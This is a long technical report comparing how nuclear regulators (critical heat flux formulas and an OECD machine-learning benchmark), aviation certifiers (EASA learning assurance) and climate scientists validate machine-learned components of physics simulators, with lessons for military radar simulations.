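Besides covering ordinary laboratory practice, the goals on experimental data address assumptions that the formula does not state. The metal grids that hold fuel rods apart also stir the water, and their design arguably affects critical heat flux more than any input to the formula. Current simulators do not represent this stirring directly. The formula accounts for it only through the test data, so it holds only for grids like those tested. Reviewers can check that the grids are alike by comparing those in the test bundle with those in the reactor, without examining the formula itself.

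Here, documenting the data achieves part of what conceptual model validation is meant to achieve. This works because engineers already know that the grids matter, so they record and compare them. If a factor nobody suspected had stayed the same in every test, the formula would depend on it too, and no reviewer would think to compare it.

Rods in a reactor produce more heat at some heights than at others, and this pattern changes over time. The NRC ranks evidence about how a model handles these patterns, and the strongest is accurate prediction for a pattern that the developer left out of the training data entirely. This test is much more demanding than holding back a random share of the data, because the model has to predict results for a condition it was not fitted to. The radar developer could run a similar test by leaving every trial of one aircraft type out of the training data.

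### Which goals replace conceptual model validation

The two goals on mathematical form are the most obvious counterpart to conceptual model validation. Reviewers ask whether the model includes every necessary input and why the developer chose its form. The best possible evidence that the inputs are complete would be a proof from first principles, but Kaizer and colleagues know of no case where understanding is complete enough to provide one. NRC staff have usually accepted the inputs that earlier models used and that engineers consider most important. They want a logical explanation for the form but don't insist on any particular equation.

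Kaizer and colleagues argue that the NRC would have no reason to reject even a formula whose form and coefficients were both guessed, if the developer had validated it appropriately, it behaved in a physically reasonable way over its intended range, and its uncertainty was known. NRC staff also give a formula no credit for containing real physics beyond what its validation demonstrates. This is close to the position Sargent calls positive economics, in which only the outputs matter. The condition about physical behavior makes a large difference, though, because someone who knows the physics has to judge the outputs even where there are no measurements to compare them with.

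Developers often build such knowledge into the coefficients deliberately. They may accept a slightly worse fit to get the right trend. Many also make the predicted critical heat flux fall to zero when the water stops flowing. This prediction is too low, because still water can carry away a good deal of heat, but the error is on the safe side and the reason for it is well known.

One goal requires the predictions to follow expected trends as each input changes. Of the goals in the group on errors, this one most closely resembles conceptual model validation, yet NRC staff have usually accepted the weakest level of evidence for it, which is plots of the model's error against each input. Errors can be calculated only where there are measurements, so these plots can't show how the model behaves in gaps in the data. Staff investigate further if they suspect inconsistent behavior. This approach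 seems reasonable for a formula that has a few terms and belongs to a family with a long history. For a neural network, reviewers should ask for the strongest level of evidence, which includes plots of the predictions themselves, and those plots should extend across the gaps.

A simulator normally checks each input against a minimum and a maximum, which together define a box. If the tests at low pressure all had low flow, and those at high pressure all had high flow, a case with low pressure and high flow would lie inside the box but far from any test. The region where analysts expect to use the model has a more complicated shape than the box. Reviewers therefore look at plots of every pair of inputs, and the developer must justify using the model in any part of the expected region where tests are sparse. The usual justifications are that the model errs on the safe side there, that the fuel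 cannot operate there, or that the tests there are not really sparse.

NRC staff have also usually required the simulator to report an error, and sometimes to stop, when an input falls outside the box. Under the same rule, the radar simulator would report an error for the small drone. If the study required drones, however, the developer would have to justify using the fitted curve in a region without trials, and could not do so from the curve alone.

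Reviewers also look for regions of the input space where a model is dangerously optimistic. They used to do this by eye, plotting the error against one input at a time. In 2015 Kaizer proposed examining up to three inputs together and applying a statistical test to any suspicious region. Recent NRC reviews that used this kind of method found several dangerous regions that required more analysis or testing. The older plots could easily have missed these regions, so 40 years of accepted models does not by itself show that the checks were strict enough.

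### From test errors to a safety limit

For pressurized-water reactors, the NRC wants a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach the transition in normal operation or in the disturbances that operators should expect. Analysts divide measured by predicted critical heat flux for each test. If these ratios follow a normal distribution, they calculate

lower limit = μ − kσ,

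where μ is the mean ratio, σ is its standard deviation and k comes from a statistical table and shrinks as the number of tests grows. Take a constructed case with 100 tests, a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Here k is about 1.93, so the lower limit is 0.884. Its reciprocal is 1.131, which analysts would round up to 1.14. The predicted critical heat flux must then be at least 1.14 times the actual heat flux at every point.

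This calculation assumes that the test errors are a representative sample of the errors in later use, so the goals on sparse and dangerous regions come before it. If the sample is unrepresentative, more tests of the same kind will make the limit more precise but won't correct it.

The errors must also be calculated with the formula and the simulator working together. In one example, a bundle of 25 rods, the simulator makes 1,728 predictions of critical heat flux, while the experiment yields one measured value. Analysts usually take the prediction at the point with the least margin, because they will use the model this way in a reactor, where they do not know the location in advance. The formula's inputs also depend on how the simulator calculates the flow. If someone changes the relevant parts of the code, Kaizer and colleagues want the developer to calculate the errors again, although the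 developer can reuse the old experiments. Testing a learned component by itself, which the defense manual allows when live data are scarce, would miss errors that arise from its interaction with the simulator.

### A benchmark with 48 learned models

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run a benchmark to test whether machine learning can improve on the lookup table. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first phase. Participants trained their models on 24,579 measurements that the NRC had released, taken from 59 sources over 60 years. All were made in vertical tubes with steady flow and uniform heating. Most models used five inputs: diameter, heated length, pressure, mass flux and quality.

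Thirty-one institutions, including the NRC, submitted 48 models. Thirty used neural networks, one used a Gaussian process, and 17 used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of thresholds and assign each group a fixed value. The organizers then tested the models on 560 measurements that participants had not seen.

| Test data | Number of measurements | Error of the best models compared with the lookup table |
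|---|---|---|
| Public database | 24,579 | 3 to 5 times lower |
| Unseen, within the database's range | about 300 | 2 to 3 times lower |
| Unseen, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | up to 2 times lower |
| Unseen, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | no comparison possible |

The unseen measurements are the fairer test, because participants had the public ones for training. Even on the unseen measurements, the best models clearly beat the table within the range of the database. Accuracy fell considerably outside that range, as the organizers expected. The tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better than the neural networks, but probably not because they captured the physics better. A tree keeps returning the same value beyond its last threshold, whereas a network may continue a slope that no longer applies.

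The organizers also checked how the predictions changed with each input. They created ten artificial series, two for each input, in which that input moved across its range in equal steps and the other four stayed fixed. Most models showed no obvious overfitting. Where data existed, the predicted effects of mass flux and quality were mostly similar across models, but they differed more for diameter. A few models gave odd results, such as a prediction that stayed constant as pressure or flow changed. Where data were missing, the models' predictions differed widely, even inside the nominal range of the database.

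That last result is an example of underspecification in a real engineering problem. Dozens of models fitted the same measurements well but gave different answers in the gaps between those measurements, so at most a few of them can have been right there. The test needed no new experiments, and a defense program could repeat it by asking several teams for networks with different architectures.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, and the heated length of the tube shows why. Le Corre and colleagues warn that length is clearly correlated with critical heat flux in the database but does not cause it. Nearly all the models used it anyway. A simple heat balance suggests one way in which this could mislead. All the heat that enters a uniformly heated tube goes into the water, so

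q = G·D·(h_out − h_in) / (4L),

where q is the heat flux, G the mass flux, D the diameter, L the heated length, and h_in and h_out the energy per kilogram of water at the inlet and outlet. Quality and pressure determine h_out. A model with all five inputs therefore lacks only h_in, and if the inlet conditions in the database do not vary too much, it can estimate q fairly well from this arithmetic. Every entry in the database describes a tube at the moment of transition, so that q is the critical heat flux. The model could score well without having learned much about boiling.

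Tests on held-back tubes would not expose this problem, because the same balance holds for them. Tests on a fuel rod with uneven heating would, because the simple link between length and local heat flux no longer applies. Two institutions left length out of their models, and another, the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, tried to address the problem by building physical knowledge into a network. Each of these steps would have been unlikely without engineers who understood the limits of length as an input.

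The heat balance can also help check the data. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) points out that some inlet values in the database were probably calculated from other quantities and could be physically inconsistent. A heat balance on each tube shows whether its recorded inputs are consistent with each other. This conservation law gives reviewers a partial check here, although Sargent doubted that much could be done to establish whether data are correct.

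Researchers have already put such models into a reactor simulator called CTF. In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025), a purely learned model had a mean error of 3.31% on held-back tube data. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) reports a harder test, in which models trained on tubes predicted critical heat flux in a bundle of 25 rods. A hybrid of the lookup table and machine learning had the lowest errors in all but one case, where the decades-old Bowring formula did best. The hybrid's results suggest that some of what a model learns from tubes applies to fuel, though this bundle was also heated uniformly along its length.

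For the benchmark's second phase, OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* plans to add tubes with uneven heating and then rod bundles. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues, 2025) compiles data for the unevenly heated tubes. The plans also include interpretability, which the first phase did not test.

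### Whether physics-based models need different rules

Joshua Kaizer of the NRC also chairs the machine-learning subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' verification and validation committee. His *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* proposes a general framework for learned models that predict physical quantities. Most existing frameworks are based on past errors, and Kaizer worries that they may miss new ones. He therefore starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible learned model, and asks reviewers to assess whether each can reasonably be shown to hold.

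Kaizer treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, where people know more than the current data show. Any framework good enough for a learned model should then work for a physics-based model too. For example, an engineer trusts the fourth-root law for a small drone because of extensive evidence about radio waves from outside the radar trials. On this view, a conceptual model is a way to bring that extra evidence into the review.

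In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) conclude that the established checks need adapting for machine learning. Conventional simulation is deductive, because modelers derive equations from conservation laws and physical properties, whereas machine learning is inductive, because it finds relationships in data, and those relationships may not be causal. They offer 16 recommendations: four on defining the problem, two on verification, three on validation, and seven on the continuing work of documentation, testing and explanation.

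Several of these recommendations apply directly to the missing conceptual model. Modelers should document the structure they chose, the alternatives they considered and the reasons for their choice, using prior knowledge such as conservation laws. They should also document the data's biases and limitations and explain how these affect the model. They should measure how much the results change with random starting points. Finally, they should explain how the model makes its predictions.

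The heat-flux formulas meet that last recommendation only in that an engineer can read one and see how its prediction depends on pressure, even though nobody fully understands why boiling behaves that way. An engineer can't read a network like this, so the NRC's acceptance of formulas without a complete theory is not a precedent for accepting networks without any explanation. Its acceptance of a guess, under strict conditions on physical behavior and range of use, is a better precedent.

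The two proposals differ most in how they would treat poorly documented physics. Under Kaizer's approach, an old simulator should get no credit for being based on physics unless someone can show what additional knowledge went into it. That would be a good rule for the undocumented defense simulators that Morse and colleagues describe. An approach that begins by separating deductive from inductive models makes it easier to give such simulators that credit without evidence.

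Jakeman and colleagues pay more attention to predictions far from any data. In their running example, modelers want to know how much ice a Greenland glacier will lose by 2100, which no experiment can cover. They report progress in estimating extrapolation error for hybrid models that combine reliable equations with a less reliable embedded part. Documentation would not solve the same problem for purely learned models, which they say still need significant research.

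### What carries over to military simulators

The NRC's method suits a military component that, like a heat-flux formula, has few physical inputs and plenty of experimental data. A network that predicts an aircraft's drag from its speed, altitude and angle to the airflow might qualify. Reviewers could plot every pair of inputs, hold back all the data from some conditions for validation, test the component inside its simulator, and make the program stop outside the tested range. The defense rules forbid validation with training data, but they contain no procedure as concrete as the NRC's for regions where data is sparse.

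The method weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Five inputs require ten plots of pairs and 20 require 190, and gaps that involve three or more inputs may still not appear in them. Even the heat-flux data are sparse. Dividing each of the five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells, so the 24,579 measurements leave at least three quarters of them empty, though many of those cells describe conditions that no reactor will meet. Twenty inputs would give 10²⁰ cells, and a military analyst would find it much harder to say which of those conditions will never occur in a battle.

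Designers and operators also keep a reactor within a bounded range of use by choosing the fuel and limiting the power. The tests use a close copy of the real fuel bundle, whereas a military program may have no copy of an enemy radar to test. The enemy can also change its equipment or look for conditions in which the program's own radar works badly, and the trials may well have left those conditions out.

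Finally, the NRC can rely on a safe direction of error. If a formula predicts the transition too early, the plant loses some power but the fuel survives, so a 14% margin can protect against much that isn't understood. A radar component has no direction of error that is always safe. Underestimating a friendly radar's range may be cautious in a study of air defense, but underestimating an enemy radar's range could send aircraft into danger. If both sides in the simulator use the same network, a single correction can't be cautious for both. The program would have to choose a margin for each intended use.

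## Documenting training data for aircraft certification

To certify aircraft software, developers write down what it must do, trace the code back to those requirements, and show that their tests exercise the code's whole structure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why a neural network cannot pass this review in the usual way. Developers cannot trace a network's weights to a requirement. The usual measure of test coverage is also useless, because every input makes some use of every neuron, so a single test case can score 100%.

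The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by placing requirements on the training data and the learning process. It calls this learning assurance, which means planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the trained model meets its requirements and works on new inputs. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explains that these requirements are needed because nobody can separate a learned model's behavior from the data and process that produced it. They go well beyond the data cards that the US Department of Defense demands for AI in weapons, so aircraft certification is where records of training data are most likely to replace the missing conceptual model, if they can do so at all.

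### What EASA asks for

The method appears in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. *CoDANN II* (2021), from EASA's joint project with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, describes a W instead. The W adds steps for managing the data, training the model and checking what it has learned, all before anyone installs the model in the aircraft.

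The developer begins with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the learned component is meant to work. For the radar network of the earlier sections, the ODD would list parameters such as cross-section, altitude and rainfall, with a range for each. The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. The ODD can also include properties of the sensor, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera. People who know the component and people who know the surrounding system then review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

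This review is the part of EASA's method closest to conceptual model validation. Before any model is trained, a radar engineer could object that the list leaves out humidity, or that small targets don't only fly low. But the ODD doesn't specify how detection range depends on any of its parameters, so the engineer has no such relationship to check against the fourth-root law.

The developer derives data quality requirements from the ODD. For each kind of data, these specify how accurate it must be, where it may come from, how people should label it, how to protect it from corruption, and how confident the developer is that it will still apply when the system enters service. The developer then collects data that meets these requirements and documents every operation on it.

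Documenting how the training data were cleaned is useful because routine cleaning can introduce assumptions. EASA's examples of cleaning include filling in missing values, generally with the mean, and capping or removing outliers. If a developer fills every gap in the humidity records with the average humidity, the network learns from weather that never occurred. EASA also suggests removing inputs that are strongly correlated with each other. In a set of trials where the small aircraft all flew low, this would mean dropping either size or altitude, but the correlation doesn't show which one affects the radar.

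Next, the developer divides the data into a training set, a validation set for making choices during training (this has little to do with validation in the sense of VV&A), and a test set. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. The developer must also record the architecture, the objective and how the network's starting weights are chosen. Anyone investigating a strange prediction should be able to trace the installed model back through the training run to the original measurements.

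EASA prefers real test data, supplemented where necessary by synthetic data, for example at the limits of what an aircraft can do. The one exception is that a network built to imitate a slower, more detailed simulation may be tested on data from that simulation alone. This data is enough to check how well the network imitates the simulation, but reviewers still need separate grounds for trusting the simulation itself.

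### Complete and representative data

EASA wants evidence that the data are both complete, meaning that they cover every part of the ODD, and representative, meaning that they follow the proportions of real operations. These requirements can conflict. If one target in a thousand is a drone, a representative set of 5,000 trials contains about five drones, and a network could get all five badly wrong with hardly any effect on its average error.

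To check completeness, a developer can divide the ODD into small boxes and count the data points in each. As the nuclear case showed, the number of boxes grows quickly, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes the problem as a significant engineering hurdle. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that EASA also anticipates pairwise coverage, in which every combination of values for any two parameters occurs at least once. This standard is weaker but easier to meet. Twenty parameters with ten intervals each have only 19,000 such combinations, and each test case covers 190 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen cases are enough. However, pairwise coverage may miss a failure that occurs only when a small target, low altitude and rain are present together.

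To assess representativeness, the collision avoidance study starts from a set of simulated encounters, defines the distribution that each parameter should have, and measures the mismatch. This method finds regions with too little data, but it depends on knowing the right distribution, and EASA admits that reliable information of this kind is hard to get. MLEAP, a European research project, concluded that each assessment of completeness needs several methods and, in most cases, a great deal of expert judgment. The right distribution is harder to know for a future war than for airlines, which fly similar routes every day and keep records of them, because a future war has no records and the enemy will have some influence over which conditions are common.

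EASA's most mathematical objective asks for a generalization bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model will do in operation than it did in development. One well-known bound on this gap, G, is

G < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Take a constructed case in which a prediction counts as wrong if it misses by more than 5%. Let d be 1,000, which is small for a neural network, and δ be 5%. With 100,000 training trials, the bound allows the error rate to be 23 percentage points higher in operation than in training. Getting that down to one point would take about 124 million trials. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and allows developers to derive them from tests instead. That works much better.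 By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent test cases limit the gap to about 1.2 points with the same confidence, however complicated the network is.

Either way, as with the NRC's safety limit, the guarantee holds only if the sample represents the cases that occur in operation, so a bound from tests on large aircraft does not apply to the drone.

### How far the rules have got

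The concept paper is not law and, by its own description, is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA can apply the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions. In November 2025 the agency issued its first formal proposal for AI rules, a set of detailed specifications that it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages. EASA's list of recent work for a September 2026 conference does not include a second stage. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may run with no person present.

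Even where the objectives are settled, developers have to work out how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA specifies neither tools nor processes.

Industry hoped to supply some of that detail through a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, but it is late. In August 2025, a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported that the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and that publication was due in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee responsible, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also apply only up to design assurance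 level C, the middle of five levels, so it excludes software whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries, more fundamentally, that the standard emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for the model itself, including its expected error, how much a small change in input changes its output, and how it behaves outside its ODD. The last two are closer to what a reviewer would learn from a conceptual model, and no record of the data can provide them.

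So far the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. One of these, a small network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend a cruising altitude, resembles a simulator component more than most aviation software does. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company documented the network's design and ODD, its training data and process, and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for approving it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard the case as proof that existing procedures are adequate.

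The case was deliberately easy. The network stood in for a known algorithm, which presumably gave reviewers something to compare it with. It was classified at level D, one below the standard's limit, because a pilot sees each recommendation and can ignore it. A detection-range network inside a battle simulator, by contrast, may produce thousands of numbers in a single run that nobody looks at individually.

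### What a data record can tell a reviewer

The practice of documenting datasets in a standard form owes much to *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that datasets come with datasheets, as electronic components do. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses. For a simulator component, a useful datasheet would list the data sources, the conditions covered, any data the developers left out, known biases, and which data came from measurements and which from other simulations.

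A reviewer then has to turn these entries into assumptions. Here are three constructed entries for the radar network:

| Entry in the record | Assumption it reveals | What the reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 trials took place over the sea | Echoes from land do not change the detection range, or no target in the study will be over land | Trials over land, or a limit on the intended use |
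| We removed 31 trials in which the operator lost the target | Such losses are errors in the trials and not part of how the radar performs | Results with the 31 trials put back |
| All data for heavy rain come from a propagation model | That model's account of rain is correct | The validation record of the propagation model |

These are good findings, and a test on held-out data would reveal none of the three. The second is the sort of decision an engineer makes quickly and forgets, and it could make the simulated radar look better than the real one in every run. The third leads the reviewer to an older model that may have a proper conceptual description.

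However, the record leaves out two things. It omits factors that nobody suspected, as with the heat-flux tests. If a technician replaced the radar's receiver halfway through the trials and nobody considered it important, the record will not include the change. The record also shows only what the network could have learned, so when the trial data fit several relations and the network has the inputs to learn any of them, the record does not show which one it learned.

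Programs may not keep such records. Morse and colleagues found that defense programs already neglect to document conceptual models, and data records are no more interesting to write. They do have the practical advantage that software can fill in much of the information (dates, sites, file versions, ranges) during the trials, but a person still has to give the reasons for excluding 31 of the trials.

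### Training data that carry their own record

A more ambitious proposal would attach the record to every single data point. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, argues that ordinary measurements record what happened but not why, while ordinary synthetic data have a known cause but describe the simulator's standard cases instead of the user's. Wilke's alternative, instrumented data, combines a real observation with a physical simulation of that same case. Each data point has six parts, which for the radar might be:

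- the recording of an echo from a trial
- a physical model of that trial, with the target's shape, the terrain and the law of propagation
- other influences that the model leaves out, such as the calibration of the receiver
- the simulated radio field
- the quantity of interest, here the detection range
- the verification and validation record, with checks on the numerical solution, comparisons with measurements, and an expert's signature.

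Because the physical model comes with the data, a developer can change one parameter and run the simulation again. If the small aircraft in the trials all flew at 300 meters, the developer can simulate the same aircraft at 5,000 meters and add the result to the training data. This breaks the correlation between size and altitude in the data, which documentation alone could not do. Reviewers could test a finished network the same way, changing one physical parameter at a time and comparing the network's outputs with the solver's.

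This idea is attractive and might work well for radar. In effect it brings the conceptual model back, since every data point now contains a description that an engineer can read and dispute. But it requires a trustworthy physical model to begin with, and developers often train a network precisely because they don't have one. Wilke acknowledges that in areas such as turbulence and fracture, the solver's own error can be the largest.

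The proposal is also at an early stage. It comes from a single-author position paper with no new dataset and builds on Wilke's earlier system, in which AI agents turn a photograph into a simulation. The agents estimate the uncertainty ranges for a single image themselves, and nobody has calibrated those estimates against measurements. A human expert still has to sign each report. Wilke hopes that much of this checking can be automated one day but has not demonstrated it.

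Wilke goes too far in claiming that a network trained on instrumented data inherits the data's known coverage, its response to interventions and the limits within which it is valid. The data can contain all of this, but the network may not learn it, since training only rewards the network for matching the examples, and many different networks can do that.

### Why a perfect record would not be enough

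The same data can produce many different networks, so reviewers would not know what a network had learned even if the record of its training data listed every relevant condition, contained no errors, and covered everything the developer could measure.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this by experiment in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They took practical deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. For each system, they kept the data and architecture the same and varied choices that aren't supposed to matter, above all the random seed, a number that sets such things as the network's starting weights. The resulting models did equally well on held-back data. They then gave the models stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe behavior outside the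 ordinary test.

The copies differed from one another, whereas unsuitable training data alone should have made them all worse in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of such differences in every application they examined, with consequences for robustness, fairness and whether the models relied on real causes.

They contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure. Winkler and others found that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict the diagnosis in those data, so using them improved the network's accuracy. A data record that mentioned the ink could have prevented the problem. Underspecification is harder to catch with a data record, because training may fail to produce a good model even when the data contain everything needed for one.

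An epidemic model makes the problem easy to see, and D'Amour and colleagues use one too. The numbers below are constructed. In the standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people therefore grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Two quite different diseases can have the same growth rate:

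| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected person per day (β) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Days infectious (D) | 5 | 20 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Infected on day 40, starting with 10 in a city of a million | 543 | 545 |
| Largest share of the city infected at once | 6% | 30% |
| Growth rate if people halve their contacts on day 40 | −0.05 | +0.025 |

After 40 days the two curves differ by less than half a percent, which no real count of cases could detect. Yet disease B fills nearly five times as many beds at its peak. If people halve their contacts, disease A dies out while disease B keeps doubling every 28 days. A health official who fitted a model to the first 40 days could get either one, depending on where the fitting program started its search. Even a perfect record of the data would be the same in both cases.

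The equations help the official in a way that better documentation would not. Anyone who reads them can see that the data determine only the difference between β and 1/D, and that the official needs to find out how long people stay infectious. A few dozen patients might be enough to measure this. With a network fitted to the same curve, the official would be just as uncertain and would not know what to measure.

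The critical heat flux benchmark has since produced a similar result with physical measurements, although its models differed in both architecture and random starting points. Wilke notes that the behavior of learned weather models under conditions absent from their training data also remains a concern. Current rules only partly address these problems. EASA asks developers to record how they initialize a network so that others can reproduce the trained model, but reproducing it does not explain why the model from seed 17 is a better guide to small targets than the model from seed 18.

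### Narrowing the choice

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behavior that ordinary tests do not guarantee, and finding ways to push training toward models with the right structure. Their results suggest that this need not make a model less accurate on ordinary data, as one would expect if a good model is already among the many that fit the data.

They describe three types of stress test, all of which would suit the radar network. Reviewers can calculate the error separately for each type of aircraft, since the average error can be low even when the error for one type is high. They can test on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as trials at another site. Or they can alter one input of a single case and check that the output changes as it should, as the defense guidebook's test does by multiplying the cross-section by 16.

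These tests need no access to the weights, but somebody has to decide what counts as passing. D'Amour and colleagues propose a contract, an explicit statement of how the model should behave, which a stress test can show the model violates. Like the list of properties that a defense program could file, the contract is only as good as its author's knowledge of radar. The tests also lose some of their value if the developer uses them to select models. A developer who trains 100 networks and keeps the three that pass has used the stress tests as a second round of training, and needs new tests to evaluate those three.

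Restricting the architecture is more powerful where it is possible. Suppose the network can only produce laws of the form R = a·σ^b, and the trials constrain the exponent b to between 0.23 and 0.27 and give a range of 100 km at 1 square meter. The predictions for a drone of 0.1 square meters then run from 54 to 59 km. The fourth-root law gives 56 km, and the unrestricted curve gave 22 km. The restriction removes nearly all of the uncertainty without any new trials, but it requires the developer to have a conceptual model and build part of it into the architecture.

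An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately, requires less work from the developer. Disagreement among its members reveals gaps in the data, as in the heat-flux benchmark, and a simulator could report that disagreement to the analyst. The average of the members' predictions is less useful. Averaging the peaks of the two diseases above gives 18%, which is wrong for both. Agreement can also mislead. Both epidemic models assume that everyone in the city is equally likely to meet everyone else, so they would make the same mistake in a city where that is false.

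Using all of these together would be reasonable, and aviation researchers seem to be moving toward this. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification methods which found that none was sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, architectural restrictions and monitoring during operation each met only some of the objectives.

A defense program could probably adopt monitoring more easily than any other part of EASA's method. The concept paper requires developers to include ODD monitoring and detection of inputs unlike the training data among the component's requirements. Like the range checks that NRC staff usually require, such a monitor would flag the small drone, but it can only warn, so an analyst who needs a number for the drone would still have to get it from someone who understands radar.

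## Finding a wrong assumption in a climate model's neural network

A developer can document training data perfectly and still not know which relation a network has learned from them. Atmospheric scientists found a relation that their network had learned, showed that it was physically wrong, and removed it. The network replaced one component of a simulator that otherwise solves the equations of physics, so it is the closest civilian parallel to a learned radar component in a defense simulator.

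### What a convection scheme does

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, typically 25 to 200 km wide, and divides each column into layers. It uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how air, heat and water move between these boxes. A thunderstorm may be only a few kilometers wide, so it fits inside a single column and these equations cannot reproduce it. Modelers therefore add a convection scheme, which uses the average temperature and humidity in each layer of a column to estimate how much the storms inside the column heat and dry each layer.

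A conventional scheme uses a closure assumption, a stated relation between those averages and the storms. Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, gives the example of schemes that allow storm clouds to form only in unstable air, where a rising parcel can keep rising. Observations published in 1979 showed less convection where instability was greater, which lowered confidence in models that used this assumption. Scientists could test the assumption separately because modelers had written it down.

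Convection schemes are among the largest sources of uncertainty in climate prediction. Simulations with a grid finer than about 5 km simulate storms directly, but running one for a century of global climate still takes too much computing. Instead, modelers run the fine simulation for a short period, train a neural network to reproduce the average effect of its storms, and put the network into a coarser climate model.

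### A network that worked until it was connected

Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, took this approach with 80 simulated days of weather on a planet covered by ocean. The fine simulation had a 4 km grid. They averaged it over blocks of 40 by 40 cells to get columns 160 km wide, then calculated what a coarse model would miss:

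change in heat = change from the coarse model's equations + Q₁

change in water = change from the coarse model's equations + Q₂

Q₁ and Q₂ are whatever is left over, so they include the effects of storms, turbulence and radiation. The network had to predict both at every level of a column. Its inputs were a measure of heat and a measure of water at each of 34 levels, plus the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight, 70 numbers in all. It had about 160,000 adjustable parameters and was trained on more than five million examples.

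The two researchers had already tested a similar network in 2018. It performed well offline, meaning on recorded data, according to *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019). It also worked in a single-column simulation after they trained it to stay accurate over several time steps. But the winds in that simulation came from the recorded data, so the network's predictions could not change them.

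When Brenowitz and Bretherton connected their new network to a full three-dimensional model, the simulation crashed within days. Extremely wet storms the size of a single grid box appeared near the equator, and the computed values eventually grew without limit. Adding layers or parameters to the network did not help.

### Tracing the fault

To find out why, they calculated the network's linear response function, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. In symbols, each entry is

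M_ij = ∂Q_i / ∂x_j,

where x_j is one input, such as humidity at 5 km, and Q_i is one output, such as heating at 2 km. The software that trains networks can compute these derivatives exactly. A reviewer without access to the weights could approximate them by changing one input at a time and running the network again.

If humidity rose by 1 gram per kilogram near a pressure of 200 millibars, about 12 km up, the network predicted more than 10 grams per kilogram per day of extra drying at every level below. This made no physical sense because real convection starts near the surface, and the heating at a given level should therefore depend mainly on the air beneath it. Kuang had found this dependence on the air below in 2018 by disturbing a simulation that produces storms directly, so Brenowitz and Bretherton could compare their network with that result.

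Storms carry water up to 12 km, where any excess disappears in about three hours. Unusually humid air at that height therefore almost always means a storm is under way below. The fine simulation saved its data only every three hours, too rarely to show that the storm came first. High humidity at that height predicted rain extremely well in the training data, and it would have done just as well in held-out data from the same simulation.

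In the coupled model, this correlation became a feedback loop. A small excess of humidity at 12 km made the network predict more rain and heating, the heating made air rise, and the rising air carried more water to 12 km. A constructed equation with one variable shows why this can get out of hand:

dq/dt = (g − d)·q.

Here q is the excess humidity, d is the rate at which it disappears, and g is the rate at which the network's reaction brings in more. With a three-hour lifetime, d is 8 per day. The excess dies away if g is 7 per day but grows about 400-fold in six days if g is 9. An offline test cannot reveal g, because the winds in the recorded data do not respond to the network's predictions.

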